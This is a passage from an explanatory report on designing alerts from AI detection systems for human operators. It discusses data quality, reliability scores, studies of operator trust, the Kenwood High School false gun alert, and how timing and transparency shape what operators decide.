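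This is slightly too pessimistic because smoke from a hidden fire may drift into view, though by then the fire has had time to grow. The employer can only estimate c, and floor area alone would be a poor guide. A battery room may take up 2 per cent of the floor but account for a much larger share of the likely fires.

### Missing and old data

Even a well-placed camera is useless if its picture has frozen. The supervisor may open the live view from camera 14 and see the loading bay as it was at 01:40, when it was quiet. The software can detect this by recording when each new picture arrives. If none has come for, say, ten seconds, it should replace the picture with a notice that the camera has stopped. Otherwise the silent phone and the normal-looking picture both give her false reassurance.

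Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed. Software on other ships and on shore uses these messages to warn of collisions. *WAY* (2025), a paper on predicting ships' destinations, cites research in which one in 14 recorded messages had incorrect or missing identification. Many small boats do not carry AIS, so a warning system that depends on it cannot detect them.

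A seafarer who later investigated accidents writes for the marine insurer Gard that many accidents occurred when crews relied mainly on the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and neglected to check radar or look out of the window. AIS calculates the risk of collision from data sent by both ships, so an error in either ship's data affects the result. Radar measures the other ship's movement directly, so it is a useful independent check.

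Old data can cause as much trouble as wrong data. Suppose the software calculates that another ship, travelling at 12 knots, will pass half a nautical mile ahead. The ship sent its last message three minutes ago and has since travelled 0.6 nautical miles. If it turned through 90 degrees just after sending the message, it is now about 0.85 nautical miles from where the software places it. This error is larger than the calculated gap between the ships, so the operator can't put much confidence in either a warning or the absence of one.

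### Separating danger from data quality

PortGuard-AIS, a collision-warning design published in 2026, separates collision risk from data quality. When the data degrade, it downgrades its warnings or withholds them. The evidence for it comes from simulation, which is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real port with tired crews and faults its designers did not think to simulate.

Separating risk from data quality helps the officer decide how to respond. Suppose software instead multiplied a risk score by a data-quality score. A dangerous approach with poor data might get 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and a mild risk with good data 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. An officer who saw only 0.27 could not tell which situation the ship was in. The officer should check the radar immediately in the first situation but may not need to do anything in the second.

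With separate scores, the system can respond differently to each combination. One possible set of responses is:

| | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **High calculated risk** | Full warning: "Collision risk. Take avoiding action." | Lower warning: "Possible collision risk. Position three minutes old. Check radar." |
| **Low calculated risk** | No warning | No warning, but a visible notice: "No reliable position for this ship." |

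Lowering or withholding warnings helps on ships where crews already receive too many alarms. But poor data can hide a collision course as easily as suggest one that does not exist. If the system withholds a warning and shows nothing else, the officer may assume the way is clear. The notice about poor data should therefore stay on the screen even when the warning is withheld. It need not make a sound, since a separate alarm for every late message would add to the overload.

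Software that scores data quality can detect old messages, gaps, and impossible jumps, such as a cargo ship that appears to move five miles in a minute. It would probably miss a false position that looked plausible, unless it could compare the position with radar or another source.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Data can be recent and complete but unlike anything the system was trained on. A model trained to distinguish smoke from clear air has no category for a cloud of flour from a burst sack, and may give it a high smoke score. Some systems therefore also score how closely each input resembles the training data.

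In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used such a score in an experiment with an AI model that assesses pictures of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They called it a reliability score. In a simple version, the software finds the most similar training pictures much as it finds similar past cases, but repeats the search at each layer, or stage, of the model's processing. The score is high if most of these pictures' labels match the model's answer at every layer, and low if the labels are mixed or change from layer to layer.

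Suppose the warehouse's software looked up 20 neighbours at each of five layers, 100 in all. If 92 of them showed smoke, a smoke alert would get a reliability score of 92.

The score can be too high or too low. A model that confuses steam with smoke may give a false alert a high score. Real smoke filmed by a new camera with a blue tint may get a low score because the colours are unfamiliar. The score can also be unreliable when a picture resembles nothing in the training data. Every picture has nearest neighbours, however distant, and those of the cloud of flour might all happen to show smoke. The software can detect this only if it also measures how far away the neighbours are.

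A high melanoma score can come with a low reliability score. In one case in the experiment, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the heatmap overlapped 90 per cent with an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was 11. The low reliability score meant that people should treat the 98 with more caution, not that the lesion was harmless.

A supervisor could make the same mistake with a smoke alert. If her phone showed "Smoke score 98, reliability 11", she might reasonably ignore the alert, although looking at the picture would be safer. A clearer message would be "Possible smoke. The picture is unusual, so the software may be wrong. Look now." The software should also report unfamiliar pictures that do not trigger an alert. Otherwise, a cobweb across the lens might hide a fire, and she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

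### Explaining limits before people start

Ventura and colleagues wanted to know whether learning about a system's limits helps people judge its output. They recruited 418 people in the UK and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw 15 skin lesions with the model's melanoma score, its reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, participants received one of five introductions:

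- no examples of the model's predictions;
- two predictions in which the model was confident;
- two in which it was not;
- one of each;
- one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, though the lesion was the same.

For each lesion, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers combined the first two ratings, which were almost identical, into one measure of trust.

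People who learned about the limits in the last introduction rated their trust at about 73 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. None of the other introductions reliably changed trust relative to seeing no examples. The increase is surprising after a demonstration of the model's weaknesses, but these people also had other information that the group without examples lacked, which may have made the model seem more familiar. A fairer comparison is with the people who saw one example of each kind, whose introduction lacked only the demonstration, and trust did not differ reliably between those two groups.

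The researchers also measured how closely each person's ratings matched the model's actual performance, using six benchmarks such as its accuracy on the cases the person had seen. The group that learned about limits differed reliably from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well trust matched performance, while the introductions explained only about 3 per cent more.

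This difference probably exaggerates how much people learned from the cases. Suppose everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw. People who saw cases where the model was right 70 per cent of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and people who saw cases where it was right 50 per cent of the time would appear badly calibrated, although none of them had learned anything. The set of cases people saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained a further 5.4 per cent.

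The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Participants had little to learn from because only the researchers could see the correct diagnoses. The statistical models of calibration over time did not work reliably, so this finding rests mainly on how trust changed. Trust fell slightly, but the fall was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers accounted for the introductions.

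Participants only rated the predictions and did not have to decide whether somebody should see a doctor, so the study cannot show whether knowing the limits would have led to better decisions.

### Showing strengths and weaknesses case by case

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) measured decisions by asking 272 people in the United States to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more or less than $80,000 a year, using a short table of facts such as age, education and working hours. Participants first practised on ten other cases, and after every decision they learned whether they had been right. Most participants had help from an AI model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

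To show the model's strengths and weaknesses, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to predict when the first would be wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups through a series of questions about their features. For each case, participants saw the main model's accuracy for people in the same group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
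|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Answer, and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer, and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did reliably better than people without AI. Their advantage was small, given that someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 80 per cent.

The researchers had chosen the eight cases that the AI got wrong so that its scores were suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. When the scores were low, the odds of accepting the wrong answer were about 45 per cent lower for people who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people, and about 39 per cent lower for people who saw its confidence, than for people who saw only its answer. When the scores were high, the odds were about 1.9 times as high with the accuracy score and 2.8 times as high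 with the confidence score as with the answer alone. The accuracy score seems slightly better in both sets of cases, but the differences between the two scores were not statistically significant.

Across all eight wrong answers, the helpful and misleading scores roughly cancelled out, so neither score reliably changed how often people accepted wrong answers overall. The gain came mainly from cases where the AI was right, in which either score roughly doubled the odds that people followed it. Information about weaknesses can therefore improve results without helping people catch more errors, because it also shows them when they can depend on the system.

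The second model, which predicted whether the first model was right, was accurate only 66 per cent of the time. It had also learned from the first model's performance on the cases that model was trained on, where it made about half as many mistakes as on new cases. People followed the second model's score even when it was misleading, so a provider would need to test such a score on new cases before showing it to operators.

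### What the two studies mean for alerts

Together, the studies suggest that information about the case at hand helps more than general statements made in advance. In the income study, telling people once that the AI was 80 per cent accurate made little difference, while scores for individual cases helped. In the skin-lesion study, a general demonstration of the AI's limits had at most a small and inconsistent effect. Everyone in the skin-lesion study also saw a reliability score for each case, so that study does not show whether such scores help.

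Feedback may explain part of the difference. Participants in the income study had 50 cases in which they could learn when the AI's scores were useful, whereas those in the skin-lesion study never found out which predictions were correct. The warehouse supervisor is in between, because she gets feedback on alerts but rarely on missed fires.

Neither study tested what happens when the system gives no alert. Participants had to consider every case, as a nurse might with a list of patients, so nobody could miss one because the system hadn't flagged it. The results therefore support showing live information about the quality of an alert, but they provide little evidence about how to make people check an area without cameras. An instruction to walk past the battery room every hour seems more promising for that than another score.

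### Unknown limits and unread lists

A provider cannot warn people about a weakness it has not discovered, but it can describe what it has tested, for example "12 warehouses with ceilings between 6 and 10 metres high, all with the lights on". An employer with a 14-metre ceiling would then know that the test results may not apply, even if nobody knows whether the height matters. Such a description is more useful than a list of known faults alone, which might lead people to think the system works everywhere else.

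A description of the tests will still not reveal every limit. Buildings differ in more ways than a tester can record, and dust or humidity might matter more than ceiling height. Systems can also fail within the conditions they were tested in. The slight rotations and changes in brightness in the skin-lesion study, for example, would hardly have seemed unfamiliar to anyone. Live scores of how unfamiliar each input is may catch some of these failures, and local tests may catch others. The warehouse could release artificial smoke in the loading bay with the lights on, with the lights off and behind a trailer, and repeat the test after a software update.

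People may also ignore a long list of limits. Microsoft says common pitfalls of these warnings include giving people more information than they can take in at the moment and giving them too little to act on. The supervisor needs to hear about a limit only if it could arise on her shift and would change what she does. For example, the supervisor of a cool warehouse does not need to know that nobody has tested the software above 40°C, though an insurer may. Others can keep the full list, and the software can show a temporary limit, such as a stopped camera, only while it lasts.

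Removing a limit is often better than warning about it. Enabling detection on more cameras, as Omnilert advises, does this, as would a light in the loading bay that cannot be switched off. Each warning that remains takes up the operator's time. If the supervisor has to check the uncovered parts of the warehouse every hour and each check takes 12 minutes, she will spend a fifth of her night on them. An employer that cannot spare this time should install more cameras or ordinary smoke detectors, because the supervisor will probably start to skip checks when lorries are waiting.

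## Who has checked the alert and who may act on it

The warehouse supervisor works alone, so she has to deal with the alert from camera 14 herself. In a school district or a hospital, one alert may reach a dozen people within seconds, some of whom are supposed to act on it while the rest receive it only for information. Each of them needs to know whether responding is their job and what the alert's review status is, meaning whether a person has checked it, what they concluded and when.

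On 20 October 2025, the principal of Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported a gun alert that her colleagues had already cancelled. The system had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun, and police responding to the report held four students at gunpoint.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, the same gun-detection software as Antioch High School. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), when the software finds an object that resembles a firearm, trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety review the alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. Other administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

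The district's account leaves out an earlier check. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, says the company's monitoring team reviewed the image first. The team thought it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand and forwarded it to the district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.

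The times below come from the district, except for the dispatch at 7:21, which comes from the students' lawsuit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
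| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside with three friends for a lift home after football practice. According to the four students' legal complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026), at least six police cars converged on the school. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun. The students sued the district, the county, Omnilert and several individuals on 17 November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

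Unlike other reports, CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation after the police search. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the district, Omnilert and the students, who are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, all say that reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes. An earlier CBS story, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, has nearly the same sentence about the cancellation but places it before the principal's account of her call.

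### What each person knew

| Person | Had | Lacked |
|---|---|---|
| District reviewers | Picture, video, location, authority to cancel | Confirmation that everyone had read the cancellation |
| Principal | Alert, video, a cancellation text she says she had not noticed | Knowledge that the review was over |
| School officer | The principal's report and screenshot | The result of the review |
| Responding police | A report of a person with a weapon and, allegedly, the picture | The result of the review |

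Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner describes what the principal did. She received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who told her that officers had cleared the grounds.

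The district now says that administrators with concerns should contact its central safety staff directly. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer, but later corrected this. If the spokesperson was unsure of the rule, the principal could hardly have been expected to recall it while looking at what she thought was a gun. She also seems to have tried to reach the right people. If she tried before 7:17, a staffed phone line might have kept the police away.

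A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation. She would have had to know about it to do that, but the Inspector General's report states that she did not see it. The complaint says that she did not acknowledge the notice, which is consistent with either account.

The principal may have doubted that the object was a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, says she wrote to the school officer that it "might not" be one. This wording is third-hand and may be inexact. If she did write something like this, her doubt was missing from the report police responded to, which described a suspicious person with a weapon.

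The responding officers lacked information that their department already had. Ten of the 15 people who received the original alert worked for the police department, and according to the complaint, all 15 were automatically notified when it was cancelled. The students' lawyer asks why these ten did not tell the responding officers that the object was a bag of crisps, but they may not have known. The complaint names only one police sergeant among the three people who reviewed the alert, and the other police recipients may never have opened it. Even if all ten had read the cancellation, they would have had no reason to warn anybody unless they knew that a colleague was sending cars to the school.

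### What the screenshot left out

According to the complaint, the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen holding the bag and sent it to the school officer, who forwarded it to the police. The screenshot did not show that the alert had been cancelled.

A screenshot of an alert does not update when someone reviews the alert, and the software has no record of who has received a copy. Omnilert's cancellation went to the people on its list, while people passed the picture from phone to phone. According to WMAR-2 News, the Inspector General similarly found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

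The picture was also 19 minutes old when the first officer arrived. Allen told the Banner that he had put the empty bag in his pocket by then. To an officer comparing the screenshot with the scene, he would have appeared to have put a gun away.

A simple remedy is to print the status across the picture. The page behind the link could have shown "CANCELLED 7:06 p.m. No weapon" over the video. If the principal took her screenshot at the time given in the complaint, the copy sent to the school officer and the police would have included those words, unless she cropped them out. A screenshot taken at 7:05 would still have shown "UNDER REVIEW" at 7:23, so the picture should also include the time and a number to call for the current status. Letting recipients forward only a link that always opens the latest version would be safer still.

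The Inspector General recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. This would solve the problem only if the app showed the cancellation on the alert itself. If the app sent the cancellation as a second message, a user zooming in on the picture could still miss it.

### The bag or the hand

The Inspector General's report states that the software did not detect the crisp bag as a threat and that the perceived threat "was based on the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". It describes an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond Allen's fingers, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesperson instead blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The district says all alerts are based on objects.

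These accounts differ less than they seem. The object in Allen's hand was a crisp bag, and both the company and the Inspector General say that the way he held it contributed to the alert. It is possible that neither the bag nor the hand position would have triggered the alert alone. Somebody could test this by running the software again on the picture with the bag edited out, and then with the hand in a different position. Without such a test, the most anyone can safely say is that the software mistook a crisp bag in a student's hand for a gun.

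The Inspector General also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software considers a moving object and not a person's race or gender. This is weak evidence, because software that receives no information about race can still make more errors for one group, for example if cameras show dark skin poorly in evening light. A better test would compare how often the system raises false alerts for Black and white students in similar situations. Allen's grandfather also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

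### Two claims about false alerts

The Banner reports the Inspector General's finding that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts required staff to notify the police. The lawsuit, quoted in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, describes more than 99 per cent of alerts as false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* shortens this to 99 per cent false positives.

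An alert can be correct and still not require the police. For example, the software might recognise a real gun on the belt of the school's own police officer. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts, 8 required a call to the police, 150 showed officers' guns and 842 showed harmless objects. More than 99 per cent of the alerts would not have required the police, but only 84 per cent would have been false positives. The share of alerts that showed a real threat could be even lower than the share that required a call, because staff may properly call the police about an object that turns out to be a toy.

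The finding about the police is the most useful to a principal because it concerns the decision she faces. She could read it as "Fewer than 1 in 100 of these alerts need the police." The alert's confidence rating, 90 per cent according to the complaint, would have given her a very different impression.

### What a review changes

Suppose 1 alert in 100 shows a real threat and, as in the warehouse example, reviewers pass on 98 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the rest. For 10,000 alerts, the results would be:

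| Status | Alerts | Real threats | Chance of a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reviewed | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Validated | 593 | 98 | 1 in 6 |
| Cancelled | 9,407 | 2 | 1 in about 4,700 |

The same picture is nearly 800 times as likely to show a real threat when reviewers have validated it as when they have cancelled it. Few other facts about an alert could make so much difference. The error rates behind this figure are invented, but the gap would be large with any reasonably careful reviewers.

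Recipients need to know who reached the latest conclusion about an alert, what it was and when they reached it, not just that a person has checked the alert. By 7:04, a person at Omnilert had checked the Kenwood alert and concluded that the object looked like a gun. At 7:06, the district's reviewers concluded that it did not. After that, a message saying "verified by a human" would still have been true, but badly misleading.

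Reviewers can also be wrong. In the table, they cancel two alerts about real threats. Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is a good rule for anyone who has only the footage the reviewers have already seen, but it would be dangerous for a principal who sees a gun from her window. She should be free to call the police at once on new evidence, but should take any disagreement about the footage they reviewed to the reviewers.

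### Alarms with a defined response

Chemical plants and refineries faced the same problem long before AI. IEC 62682, an international standard for alarm systems in such industries, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, also calls for a defined response to every alarm. Before engineers add an alarm, they record its likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how much time there is. The related US standard, ISA-18.2, has a separate category for conditions that operators only need to be aware of, and plants must display these separately from alarms.

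The district's procedure required the reviewers to validate or cancel the alert. The principal was only supposed to be aware of it, but she received a picture of an apparent gunman at her school, and few people would see that and conclude that they didn't need to act.

The comparison has limits. A plant operator usually sits at a console that shows each alarm's current state, whereas the Kenwood alert went to 15 phones in two organisations. A pressure alarm also has a few known causes, and an engineer can work out the right response months ahead. Nobody can plan every detail of the response to a possible gun, but the district could have settled in advance who would decide whether to call the police, and included that in every message.

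### A message for each role

An alert that goes to several people should therefore give its current status, who checked it, what they concluded, who may act and what the recipient should do next. The first three can be the same for everyone, but the last two depend on the recipient's role. These invented messages show how the Kenwood alert could have read.

| Recipient | 7:04, under review | 7:06, after the review |
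|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | "Possible gun outside Kenwood High. Watch the video, then validate or cancel." | "You cancelled this at 7:06. The principal has not confirmed. Call her." |
| Principal | "Possible gun outside. School Safety is checking and will call the police if needed. Stay indoors. If you see a gun yourself, call 911." | "CANCELLED 7:06. School Safety watched the video and saw no weapon. You need do nothing. To question this, call the duty officer." |
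| Police staff | "Possible gun at Kenwood High. Under review. No request for officers yet." | "CANCELLED 7:06. School Safety saw no weapon. Do not send officers because of this picture." |

The district could also have waited until 7:06 before telling the principal anything. The complaint says the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert. Waiting for the district's own review would have spared the principal the alarming picture, but in a real attack she would have had up to two minutes less to lock doors.

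An early message makes sense if it is used only to request precautions that do little harm when the alert is false. Keeping people indoors for two minutes does little harm, but sending armed officers to confront teenagers could get somebody shot. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem".

Early messages also need a time limit. If nobody has reviewed the alert after two minutes, the system should show this and pass the decision to a named deputy, because "under review" would otherwise suggest that somebody is looking at it.

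For the warehouse supervisor, the message can be shorter: "Possible smoke, camera 14. Nobody has checked this. Open the picture now. You may clear the building without asking anyone." If the company hired a monitoring centre, the second sentence would change to "The monitoring centre checked the video at 02:14 and saw what is probably smoke." The permission to clear the building should stay, because a fire could spread while the supervisor rang a sleeping manager.

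### Fewer recipients and better practice

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Each additional recipient is another person who could misread one. The students' lawyer says that the county has 12 false alerts a day. If each went to 15 people on 180 school days a year, staff and police would receive 32,400 false alerts. If one in 10,000 of those led somebody to miss a cancellation and call for armed officers, it would happen about three times a year. With five recipients per alert, it would happen about once. However, a shorter list might leave out someone who knows the school and could recognise a danger that the reviewers miss.

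A principal also gets little practice with alerts. At 12 alerts a day across the county, a school with 60 of the 9,500 cameras that the Inspector General counted would get about one every 13 days. The central reviewers would handle more alerts in two days than the school's principal would in most of a school year.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before it switched Omnilert on, but they could not confirm this because it provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. UA.News reports that, according to the report, the Kenwood principal had received no Omnilert training, though the missing logs alone would not prove that.

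The Inspector General recommended training twice a year for executive staff and the police. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also said it would add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training. The police department promised to remind school officers of the after-hours procedure.

Reminders to check alerts are probably the weakest safeguard. In Skitka's flight simulations, telling students that they must check every recommendation did not reliably reduce errors. It would be better to send administrators a test alert, cancel it 90 seconds later and see who notices the cancellation. Most emergency drills rehearse a real danger, so staff may never have practised standing down.

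### Would explaining the model have helped?

The district's reviewers recognised the bag within two minutes by looking at the footage, without needing an explanation of the software's reasoning. The principal had the footage too, and a coloured patch over Allen's hand would have marked the part of the picture she was already enlarging. It might even have kept her looking there longer while the cancellation was out of sight.

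An explanation might have been more useful earlier, when Omnilert's monitoring team was deciding whether to forward the image. If the software had shown that the angle of the hand contributed most to its score, the team might have looked more closely at the object. A closer look seems unlikely to have changed their decision, because the company's spokesperson said the object looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it was not one.

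The word "cancelled" across the picture would have given the principal a much clearer reason to stop than knowing how rarely alerts required the police. Knowing that might have made her more cautious, but a principal who believes she can see a gun may reasonably decide that this is the rare real case.

The responding officers were even further removed from the software. The complaint quotes one as telling the students afterwards that "AI is not the best", so at least one officer was willing to doubt it. The department said the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. The lawsuit claims that this information included the picture and that they failed to look at it before drawing their guns. Even a careful look might not have reassured them, because Omnilert's own staff had mistaken the bag for a gun. The officers would have learned far more from a message such as "Camera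 software raised this. School staff checked it at 7:06 and saw no weapon" than from any account of how the software works.

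## How much to show, when and in what order

The Kenwood principal's phone had received the cancellation, but she was looking at an enlarged picture of what seemed to be a gun. Operators can miss information they already have if it appears in the wrong place or at the wrong moment. The warehouse supervisor would benefit from knowing the odds, the reasons, the system's limits and the review status, but she can't read it all at 02:13 while smoke may be filling the loading bay.

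### What, why and what next

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort the information a system can show into three levels. They wrote mainly about soldiers who supervise robots and planning software. They started from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The three levels are:

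1. what the system is doing, including its goals and the actions it proposes;
2. why, including its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account;
3. what it expects to happen, including the chance of success or failure and how uncertain the prediction is.

For the warehouse, level 1 would be "Possible smoke, loading bay" and level 2 would be "A grey plume is rising beside the trailer". Level 3 might be "If this is a fire, smoke could block the way out within six minutes". A smoke detector doesn't predict this, so the employer would have to work it out in advance from what the building contains.

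In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. They also do not expect more transparency to mean more trust.

### Adding the levels one by one

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the levels of transparency by adding them one at a time. Each participant directed uncrewed vehicles on eight simulated missions at each level. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions made the recommended plan the wrong choice.

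The table uses figures from Bhaskara's (2017) review of such experiments, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The first row is calculated from the gains she reports, and the last column combines the other two, weighted by five right plans to every three wrong ones.

| What the display showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
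| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 62.5 per cent of the time. Reasons helped people accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", helped almost only with rejecting wrong ones. Neither addition measurably increased response time or workload.

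These are good results, but the conditions were favourable because the information accompanying the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. A real product's estimates of its own uncertainty can also be wrong.

In other experiments in Bhaskara's review, the fullest display was not always the best. In one, participants guided a convoy and received advice to change route. They accepted wrong advice less often when the display gave a reason, such as dense fog. When it also gave the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. The researchers thought the extra detail had created ambiguity, which seems plausible, since a driver may not know whether fog reported an hour ago is still there. In another experiment, people understood a robot's behaviour best when they saw its predicted outcomes, and adding information about uncertainty did not help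 further.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* later summarized similarly mixed findings. Transparency usually makes people's use of automated advice more accurate and seldom slows them down, but some studies found no benefit or found that people agreed with the advice too readily.

The suggestion that people in a hurry need only levels 1 and 3 was still untested when Bhaskara wrote, so it is sensible only as a starting point for an alert.

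### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Showing less at first can also make people think. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a task that interrupts quick, habitual judgement. With AI advice, this usually means making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested when to show people an AI's suggestions in an online experiment with 199 participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

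When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people using the three forcing designs. Forcing also raised the rate of picking the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent, but people without any AI picked it 49 per cent of the time on the same meals. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

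Forcing did not make people more accurate across all the meals. They identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. These averages imply that people with forcing did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

Forcing also made the system less pleasant to use. Participants rated its complexity at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

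Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got both ingredients right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without it. For the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent could have been chance. But forcing also helped both groups find the main source of carbohydrate, with a gain of 21 points for those high in the trait and 17 for the others, so the difference between the groups is less clear than the first comparison suggests. Only the people who enjoyed mental effort trusted the forcing designs less and liked them less.

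A button that reveals the AI's advice is the mildest of the three designs, and newer evidence suggests that it does little to improve accuracy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 people on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. When advice was available only on request, people asked for it in 27 per cent of cases. They were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it, and they agreed with advice more often when they had asked for it.

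### Advice under time pressure

People in a hurry depend more on advice they see first. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. Some participants worked against a timer. Under time pressure, seeing the AI's suggestion first made people faster than the other arrangements did, but made them accept more wrong suggestions. The researchers did not see this difference among people working without a timer.

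In another experiment, 159 people worked on blocks of puzzles, some timed and others not. People who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timer was gone. A supervisor who gets used to rushing through alerts on busy nights might likewise keep rushing on quiet ones.

Deciding before seeing the system's answer does not reliably protect people who are short of time from the system's errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and made a final decision. The system's answers improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces only briefly. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell at all three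 viewing times.

The faces had disappeared by then, so participants could not look again, and the system made only two errors at each speed. The result is still a reason not to rely on a first impression alone. An alert system should keep the picture on the screen while the operator decides.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send. More transparency made their decisions more accurate but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

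### When reflection is too slow

An alert is itself the AI's answer, so the supervisor cannot decide about camera 14 before seeing it. The nearest equivalent would be to show her the live picture without a highlighted region or a written reason, ask what she sees and then reveal the rest. Whether there is time for this depends on how much slack she has:

slack = time until danger − time to detect the fire − time to carry out the response

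Suppose smoke would block the way out six minutes after a fire starts. If the software takes one minute to detect the fire and clearing the building takes four, the supervisor has one minute to notice the message, look and decide. If she needs 20 seconds to find and unlock her phone, a 30-second forced wait and a ten-second look would use up the rest. Without the forced wait, she could easily fit in the look, but she still wouldn't have time for a three-minute walk to the bay.

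Forced reflection is too slow whenever it uses up the slack, and makes more sense where the slack is long and a mistaken response does serious harm. A nurse who has an hour to assess a patient could record her own opinion before opening the sepsis score. The reviewers in Baltimore County spent up to two minutes on the Kenwood alert, and could have noted what they saw in the student's hand before seeing the software's confidence.

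### What to show in seconds

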